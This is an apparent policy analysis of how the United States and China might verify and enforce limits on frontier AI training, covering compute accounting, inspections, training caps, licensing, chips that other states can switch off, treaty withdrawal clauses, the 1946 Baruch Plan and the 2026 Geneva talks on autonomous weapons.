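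*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November. It divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Examples are an audit of computing records, a test inside sealed hardware and a limit on network connections. The researchers regard the three types as complementary and say that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

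*Mechanisms to Verify* describes a form of "compute accounting". Inspectors first count a data centre's chips to calculate how many chip-hours it has available. The operator keeps a register of every job. The inspectors check as much of the register as they can, then assess whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

Suppose the limit for a training run is 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip working at about 40 per cent of its top speed would need roughly 69 million hours to reach it. A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can verify 80 per cent of them, 17.5 million remain unverified, about a quarter of what the run needs. But four such centres would have about 70 million unverified hours, enough for the run, so inspectors have to add up the unverified hours across the whole country.

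To check the register without reading all of it, inspectors could pick jobs at random and run them again to see whether the results match. If a fraction f of the jobs is false and the inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of finding at least one false job is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the jobs are false, inspectors who repeat 50 of them have a 92 per cent chance of detecting a false one. If 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and inspectors would need to repeat about 300 jobs to reach 95 per cent. The host must therefore give up more secrecy to rule out smaller violations. Inspectors can already count chips and audit records, but repeating secret jobs requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, and none exists.

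A developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and an evaluator doesn't want to reveal its test questions, since the developer could train the model to pass. An article in Lawfare explains the general solution, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can confirm that the right code ran on the right data.

In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, both sides review the testing code. The developer loads its encrypted model and the evaluator loads the encrypted test into a protected part of the chip. The chip runs the test and releases a score. The evaluator must also confirm that this is the model the developer actually uses, for instance by checking that its weights match those of the deployed model.

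Recent chips already have the necessary feature, called confidential computing, but it is probably not secure against every method available to a state. The science of testing is another weakness, because even a perfectly private test proves little if it measures the wrong thing. The idea has some support in China, where Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This suggests that proof may be easier to discuss in Beijing than inspection, although Dong's argument is not a commitment by the Chinese government.

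One infrastructure measure would limit the connections between chips. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending text in and out. A data centre could therefore group its chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve users efficiently but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would check and monitor the equipment without needing to see the code.

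*Mechanisms to Verify* judged in 2024 that this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would be useful only at data centres whose owners agree to run models and not train them. Better methods of training across distant chips could weaken it over time.

More ambitious designs would attach special hardware to chips and let it report on any computation. Among the experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, optimists thought these designs could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought this was impossible. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their plan requires special-purpose hardware in data centres and one jointly verified centre for private computations.

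Rivals would also have to trust the equipment, since a device that one side built might contain a hidden way in. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite as a precedent the 1988 tests in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods for checking a limit on the size of such explosions. The two governments ratified that limit in 1990, sixteen years after they had signed it.

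Until better verification tools are ready, a pause would be expensive to verify. David (in Somerville) (2026), who claims no special expertise, argues in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better verification would allow the centres to reopen for permitted work. A government that dislikes inspectors would then have to weigh admitting them against leaving its chips idle.

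### Foreign inspectors inside laboratories

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that nobody needs to wait for these inventions. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors to work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything.

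According to the commentary, most of what inspectors would need already exists. Companies log their experiments to keep track of compute, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for signs of a violation, then examine the suspicious cases themselves.

This access would let inspectors check things that counting chips cannot reveal, such as whether AI systems were designing their successors without human direction, how long agents worked alone, and which abilities the later stages of training were meant to improve. A training cap leaves research legal partly because research is hard to observe from outside. An agreement that put inspectors on site could restrict some of it.

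AI Frontiers answers the objection that neither government would let the other in by arguing that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs and share breakthroughs on company message boards, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. A country that refused inspection would struggle to protect its projects from theft or sabotage. Rival governments have also accepted inspections before, when American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases.

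Warhead inspections are a weaker precedent for AI inspections than they appear. Warhead inspectors learned how many weapons the other side had, which was most of what the treaties needed, without learning how to build better ones. Inspectors reading an AI laboratory's code would see methods that their own country could copy the next day. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft treaty described earlier, also concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

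Full access would still be a large concession, even though some information already leaks. The US government already objects when Chinese companies distil American models, which takes only the models' answers, so it will not readily hand over the code. Even friendly rivals under the same government hesitate to give each other access. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, which would have exposed far less than whole-lab inspection.

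The exchange would also be unequal, because American developers are ahead and Chinese inspectors could learn more than American ones. This might not matter during a slowdown, but if the agreement collapsed, China would keep what it had learned. The United States might therefore refuse inspections unless it thought a collapse unlikely. China would worry too, because American inspectors with access to internal messages would probably learn about dealings between Chinese companies and the state. Both countries' armed forces will object to inspections of military work, but if that work is exempt, it could include a forbidden project.

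A neutral inspectorate might weaken some of these objections. States can already reject individual IAEA inspectors, and an AI agency could allow the same. But inspectors would still remember what they learned, and many qualified inspectors would be former or future employees of the companies they inspected. China also lacks a clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier AI risks, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, so it is unclear which Chinese institution would run such an exchange.

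AI Frontiers does not expect the two governments to accept inspectors in ordinary times. It argues that a severe shock, such as mass unemployment or a dangerous accident, could quickly change their minds, and that inspections could then begin with existing technology. This argument is persuasive, because the objections concern what governments are willing to reveal, and a frightened government may be willing to reveal a great deal. But inspections that begin only after a shock would not protect against the first one.

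### What inspectors could still miss

Inspectors can only watch the laboratories they know about. To find the rest, they would have to trace chips or search for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify* considers chips the more reliable target because so few companies make them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Records of production and sales could show how many chips exist, and inspectors could compare that total with the number states declare.

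Searching for buildings works best when they are large. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis that found it possible to detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. It stresses that this is a single analysis, that nobody has established the smallest detectable facility, and that little research exists on deliberate concealment. Barnett estimates that a facility of that size may already be enough to train a frontier model, and better algorithms will let smaller ones do the same.

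Nuclear inspectors use records, visits, cameras and satellite images, and they also take samples from surfaces and soil that can reveal nuclear work that has already stopped. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue in the building, so AI inspectors would have to rely mostly on records that the developer controls and on the memories of the staff.

This makes employees unusually valuable as witnesses. *Mechanisms to Verify* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims, including claims about research that cannot be tested by counting chips. But the state under suspicion also has the most power over these witnesses, and promises to protect them are least reliable in the countries where they are most at risk.

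*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may constrain an agreement before these technical limits do. It leaves open how to respond to a violation once it is detected. Detection deters a government only if that government expects a response. If a treaty gives outsiders the power to respond, its members give up freedom of decision as well as secrecy.

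## Limits, shutdown powers and outside enforcement: which decisions states give up

A government that admits inspectors still decides what AI its country builds. A training cap takes away part of that decision, and other proposals give it to an international official, a committee of foreign governments or a rival that can switch off the country's chips. Predictions of how governments would respond are mostly inferences from their general positions on AI and from which controls on earlier weapons they accepted or refused.

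### Training caps and research bans

Published proposals would start regulating training runs at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), *International Agreements on AI Safety*. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires an international technical body to approve and monitor any run above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the treaty, China would have to forbid its developers from repeating a training run of that size.

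To make the cap enforceable, the draft also requires anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so owners below the limit could not realistically break the cap. But the rule would also cover universities and small companies that have never trained a model anywhere near the frontier.

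A state also has to consider who can change the limit. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and each has a veto. Any amendment they agree on takes effect for every party. Both countries would give up some freedom of action, but other states would also give up their usual right to reject amendments.

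The American government has rejected much weaker rules, and MIRI concedes that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the agreement. China might find a cap easier to accept, because a low common limit would make America's larger stock of chips less useful for training, but the cap would also end China's chance of overtaking the United States. A country with no frontier developer would lose little at first, but it might still refuse a rule that two other governments can rewrite. China has argued that every country may choose how it develops AI, which is hard to reconcile with a council of two governments.

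Better algorithms would steadily weaken a cap on training, so MIRI's draft also restricts research. Developers could use only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and governments would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so the ban would directly affect few people.

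MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The ban would require governments to tell their scientists what they may not study. In the United States, it would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds, although the country already restricts the publication of nuclear research. The ban could hurt China and smaller states more than the cap would, because they could no longer make up for a shortage of chips with better methods.

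### Licences and a shared laboratory

Unlike a cap, which applies the same rule to everyone, a licensing system requires someone to judge each case. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives that job to a new international agency. Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all its training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to its data. The agency could refuse a run if it got too little access, and could halt one that showed worrying abilities. If the agency didn't respond within thirty days, the run would be approved, but the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, subject to appeal.

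This agency would answer to a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and the other ten members would be elected by region. Most decisions would need only a majority. Small states would have far more influence than under MIRI's two-member council, and they could outvote the United States and China on what American and Chinese companies may train. This makes the design easier for small states to accept but harder for the United States and China, whose membership matters most.

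Scholefield and colleagues propose a less centralised system, in which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Several governments already have such institutes. A government would accept this much more readily if only its own institute could pause its developers, but its rivals would then have to trust that institute to act.

Some American reluctance comes from outside the government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic rules, and that private governance organisations can work across borders more easily than governments. Some of the companies that would need licences are more open to international control. OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's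 *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing down would probably be a good thing if it were possible. American drug companies helped turn their government against inspections for biological weapons, so support from the leading AI developers could matter, although a general call for oversight does not commit them to handing over their code.

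Scholefield and colleagues describe three proposals that would let only one laboratory in the world build the most capable systems. A "Multinational AGI Consortium" would do all training above 10^24 FLOP. A "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" would take over at 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could go beyond 2.5 × 10^25. The third proposal replaces numerical limits with a judgment about tolerable risk. All three would end the race at the frontier because the laboratory would have no competitors.

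The United States would have the most to lose, because its companies would have to stop their most advanced work and probably share what they know. China would gain access to methods it lacks, but would want to know where the laboratory was, who ran it and who could use its models. Smaller states might welcome research they could never afford, provided they received a share in it. Finke points out that a successful laboratory could become powerful relative to any single member, which gives every government a reason to hesitate. If the laboratory could not open without a particular state, that state could keep everyone else's restrictions in force by refusing to join.

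### Chips that other states can switch off

A country can ignore a cap or leave a laboratory, so some proposals would give other states direct control over its hardware. The notes on withdrawal in MIRI's draft treaty describe three ways to do this, though the treaty requires none of them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip that would disable the chip unless several governments kept renewing its licence. Or countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement.

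When governments disagree, chips with a switch keep running until a rival turns them off, while chips with a lock stop unless the other governments keep approving their use, so one government could cause a shutdown just by delaying. Either control could stop far more than forbidden training, because the same chips run AI for businesses, hospitals and armed forces. A government would have to trust its rival not to use the control during an unrelated crisis, and trust the engineers to keep criminals from using it.

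The United States and China would probably resist a lock on their own chips more than a cap, though each might happily accept a lock on the other's. Many smaller states already depend on foreign suppliers and would lose less. They might even prefer a lock controlled by several governments to the present arrangement, in which Washington can cut off access alone. Finke assumes that no such system will exist. In that case, a great power would lose little materially by breaking the agreement, and concern for its reputation would be the main restraint.

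### Penalties that no member can veto

A treaty can also authorise other states to punish a violation. MIRI's Executive Council could demand that a country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions against it. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a penalty against themselves. Nuclear control has the same weakness because of the Security Council veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) recommends that AI governance prevent powerful members from shielding themselves.

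Under the majority rule in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, no state could block a penalty alone. Small states already risk penalties they can't block, because they have no veto in the Security Council. For a permanent member, giving up that power would be a large concession, though the United States proposed it for nuclear energy in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and the new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to discuss how to control them. In March, consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed a plan for the State Department, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They did not believe inspections would be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every dangerous plant itself and license the harmless ones. *International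 Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants among countries so that none would have an advantage if the system collapsed.

The report contained no penalties and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on transparency and cooperation instead. The consultants thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other countries time to go to war.

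President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. According to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972), the officials and scientists behind the original report unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they considered unworkable. Truman sided with Baruch. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005) and presented a plan that differed from the report in several ways.

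The authority would still own or manage all activities that could threaten world security, but private companies could go on mining under its supervision. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States had insisted on the veto a year earlier, when countries were writing the UN Charter, because it did not want other governments to send American forces into battle without its consent. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and destroy those it had.

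The Soviet Union objected to nearly every part of the plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because the authority would interfere in matters that belonged to each state. He said the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty, and that removing the veto would destroy the principle that the great powers had to agree on questions of security. The order of the steps was also a problem, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have learned a good deal in the early stages and then stopped before giving up much.

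Gromyko presented a counter-proposal on 19 June. All countries would first agree to ban nuclear weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, a UN committee would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would remain. His plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb, while under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have taken the greater risk first.

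In December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council made no decision. Talks went on for three more years, and the Soviet Union came to accept periodic inspections but not permanent inspectors. In 1947 it also suggested that the control body could make some decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the United States missed a chance to find out how far that offer went. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November.

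*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity. That is part of the explanation, but the bargain was also a poor one for the Soviet Union. It would have renounced the bomb before building one, while American scientists still knew how to make one. The vote of ten to none, with two abstentions, also shows that without its veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on a disputed penalty.

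A better text might not have produced an agreement either. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks could have failed for several independent reasons, including rising mistrust and conflicts of interest around the world. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that the veto was worth fighting over, because the only real penalty for a great power would have been war, and a vote could neither start nor prevent one.

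### What carries over to AI

The leading country in AI would face the same suspicion if it proposed a freeze, because a freeze preserves its lead. The order of steps would matter for the same reason. If China had to declare all its chips, including smuggled ones, before American laboratories opened their doors, it would be in a similar position to the Soviet Union. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded in the 1960s because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers have a similar understanding of what would make AI stable.

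In some ways AI is harder to control than nuclear energy was. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments owned the early nuclear industry, while private companies develop most AI and people already use it throughout the economy. Hiroshima had shown the danger of nuclear weapons, but the danger from advanced AI is still partly theoretical. Nuclear weapons also stop adding much security once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so a country may always see some benefit in developing it further.

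Other differences make agreement easier today. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, while today's great powers trade and have much better information. The technological gap is also smaller. American science advisers estimated in 1944 that other countries might catch up in four years, whereas Chinese AI models are about seven months behind American ones. A freeze would therefore leave China much closer to the leader than it would have left the Soviet Union. Still, this is only one historical case, as Zaidi and Dafoe stress, and a single large shock could have changed the result.

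### The right to leave

When critics complained about lost sovereignty, Baruch replied that every treaty reduces it and that countries sign voluntarily. Wu adds that Baruch could have mentioned their right to withdraw. A government that is unsure about a treaty will accept more if it can leave later, so its consent depends partly on an exit clause.

In a paper presented in July 2026, Finke surveyed how earlier agreements end. The survey covers the START treaty on nuclear arsenals, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the ozone agreements. None defines a point at which it has achieved its purpose and can stop. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. Several of the security treaties let a country leave if it decides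 that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Notice periods range from three months for the Biological Weapons Convention to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty.

An AI agreement would need something more, because most proposals expect the limits to loosen once AI is safe enough. Finke judges possible conditions for loosening them by four criteria and ranks them in this order:

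1. **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen.
2. **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state whose assessment changes has a realistic way out.
3. **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. **Precedent:** a similar condition has worked before.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic benefits from it. Accuracy comes first because governments that expect large benefits will care more about lifting the limits at the right time. No condition scores well on every criterion. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the limits would end whether or not AI had become safe. A right to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty best but scores low on accuracy and verifiability.

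Finke's solution combines several of these. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could also withdraw with four months' notice after extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, although the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve months. A member that gives notice on the day an outsider starts building is free to train when the outsider is, but if it takes a month to notice the construction, it starts a month late. Finke adds that better monitoring of outsiders' chips or faster construction would change the calculation. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, since about 72 per cent of the 86 agreements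 in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

MIRI's draft treaty makes leaving much harder. A state has to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over its larger groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Other members may still act against it afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. Finke lets members leave so that they can keep ahead of an outsider, while MIRI expects the members to stop the outsider and so has no reason to let anyone race it. But under MIRI's clause, the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI compute to leave, and it is hard to see who could make it comply.

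### Whether easy exit weakens the commitment

If every member can leave in four months, each has a reason to keep its staff, chips and plans ready, and to suspect that others are doing the same. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* cites North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003 with limited consequences, as a sign that voluntary agreements are fragile. MIRI accepts that the sanctions that followed did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

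North Korea is the only country to have left the NPT, and none has left the biological weapons, nuclear ban or ozone treaties. The effect of a departure depends on who leaves. The NPT continued without North Korea, and the Paris Agreement continued when the United States withdrew. But the ABM Treaty ended when the United States left in 2002, because it was between two rivals. An AI agreement that relied on the United States and China would be just as vulnerable to either one leaving.

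Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. But the naval treaty is better evidence for delaying the right to withdraw than for removing it, because it bound its members for about fourteen years and then let any of them end it with two years' notice, which Japan eventually gave.

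A state might still be able to leave if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. International law allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, under narrow conditions, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up might qualify. A government that feels trapped can also cheat in secret, which is worse for the other members than an announced withdrawal because it gives them no time to respond. A short notice period weakens the commitment, but it gives the other members some warning and may be needed to get the leading states to sign. A reasonable compromise would be to start with a longer period, which members could shorten if an outsider came close to catching up.

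### Which measures states would resist most

The table orders the measures from least to most resistance, mainly with the United States and China in mind. Penalties that no state can veto rank below chips that others can disable, because a great power could still defy a vote, but its chips could be disabled without its consent. A smaller state might rank both measures lower and object more to a training cap that two other countries control.

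| Measure | What a state gives up | Likely objectors | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training cap with a right to leave | Training above the limit | United States; small states with no say in the limit | Precedent: limits on warships and missiles. Stated position: the US rejects global AI governance |
| 2. Research ban | Control over what its scientists may study | United States, China | Inference |
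| 3. International licensing | The final decision on each large training run | United States; China if others can outvote it | Stated position for the US; inference for China |
| 4. Single shared laboratory | Building the most capable AI at home | United States above all | Precedent: Soviet rejection of international ownership in 1946. Inference for AI |
| 5. Penalties without a veto | Protection from punishment by a majority | All five permanent members of the Security Council | Precedent: American insistence on the veto in 1945 and Soviet insistence in 1946 |
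| 6. Chips that other states can disable | Control of hardware it already uses | United States, China | Inference |

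## Military AI: exemptions and vetoes

The strongest resistance to any of these measures would come from armed forces, and most AI agreements avoid the problem by excluding defence. In negotiations specifically about military AI, the United States and Russia have so far refused binding rules. The latest attempt failed in Geneva in November 2026, although most participating governments wanted a treaty.

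### Why states guard defence most closely

A government that caps civilian AI training and later regrets it has lost money and time, but one that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps may lose a war. Even the International Court of Justice hesitated over this risk in 1996, when the UN General Assembly asked whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges said they could not decide about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival.

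Military strength is also relative. An air-defence system is worth less once the other side has drones that can beat it, whereas a hospital loses nothing when a hospital abroad buys the same diagnostic system. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. They want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

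If Brekelmans meant this literally, verification would help less than in the trust dilemma described earlier, because a government would gain by arming even if it knew its rival was holding back, unless the rival then responded.

Verification is harder for weapons too. An army can't show inspectors how its drones choose targets without helping an enemy to deceive the drones. The inspectors at Votkinsk could recognise a banned missile by its size, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may be physically identical to one that attacks on its own. A software update could also remove the need for approval the day after an inspection.

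### What the European exemptions leave out

The EU's AI Act regulates civilian AI more strictly than most laws do, but Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a defence ministry or a private contractor. This exclusion is consistent with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state.

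The Council of Europe's AI convention has two separate exemptions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty, just as the organisation's statute has excluded it from all the organisation's work since 1949. Article 3(2) lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

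Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the national security exemption and a similar one for most private companies to limit what the convention achieves. Germany, France and several other EU members had preferred a treaty that many countries would join to an ambitious one that few would adopt. They gave up little by accepting a flexible treaty, because the AI Act would bind them anyway. The United States had also pressed for flexibility.

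These exemptions are hardest to apply when one model has both civilian and military users. Suppose a European company sells a general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and an army. Because it sells the model commercially, the company must meet the AI Act's requirements for such models, which include documentation (Article 53) and, for the most capable ones, risk assessment (Article 55). If the army then adapts the model to pick out targets in drone footage, that use falls outside the Act. The company's tests for civilian customers may be of little use for estimating how often the adapted model misclassifies farmers as soldiers.

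The word "exclusively" limits the Act's military exemption. According to Recital 24, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes is still covered, and a military system becomes covered if, say, the police start using it. But the Act does not apply to a model that an armed force trains for itself and never releases. The Council of Europe's convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" without the word "exclusively", so a government has more room to argue that the treaty does not cover a model with some military uses.

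A similar exemption would do more damage to an international training cap, because each government would decide which of its training runs were military. In the earlier example of three large states, exempting the military's 30 per cent of their training left the cap covering 63 per cent of the world's total. If the states relabelled enough projects to raise the military share to 50 per cent, coverage would fall to 45 per cent, even if no state left and no chips were moved. A defence exemption makes some sense in a law about product safety or citizens' rights, but less in a treaty meant to prevent loss of control, because a model that nobody can switch off is just as dangerous when a defence ministry funds it.

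### The autonomous weapons talks before November 2026

The main negotiations on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive suffering or to strike civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

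The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The legal news service Jurist cites a UN definition of them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. It is unclear whether anyone has used one. Swissinfo reported in autumn 2026 that the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could not confirm any use. But activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) believe drones have already struck targets independently in a few places.

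Supporters of a treaty have struggled with the consensus rule for years. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a ban, describes an earlier round in which the two countries objected even to calling human control a critical issue. In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts the carefully limited task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025).

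The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* describes it as an agreed definition and a first step towards treaty talks. But Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, a legal group that campaigns for a treaty.

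### How the Geneva conference weakened its text

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, and the ICRC had asked for one within a year.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of talks on autonomous weapons. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes the objection to a dispute over observers' rights. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations continued informally to get around its veto. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according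 to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. According to Løvold, the plan was then scaled back.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
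| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify how existing law applies |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

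Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, negotiators announced that the parties would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be a binding protocol.

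The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because the experts must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report, emphasises that the instrument may carry no legal obligations. Both descriptions fit the wording, but the new mandate keeps the two features that held back the previous one, consensus and an open legal status.

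Reports differ on how many states wanted binding rules. The Guardian counted more than 100, Swissinfo nearly 100, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots 98 halfway through the conference. The coalition's figure includes states that were only open to negotiating. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Support therefore grew quickly, though some supporters are not parties to the convention and have no vote in it.

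Opposition extended beyond Russia and the United States. NPR reported that Israel had also signalled reluctance beforehand. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye resisted binding rules too, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol and France wanted a mixture of binding and optional parts. Russia's veto may have spared some of these governments from objecting openly, in which case persuading Russia alone would not have produced a treaty.

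### The case for refusing binding rules

Russia argues that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. That law does forbid attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon an army uses. The United States prefers voluntary norms.

Militaries also have practical reasons to want autonomy. Since the 1980s, ships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish its attack alone is still useful. A treaty that defines autonomous weapons carelessly could ban the ships' guns along with the weapons people fear.

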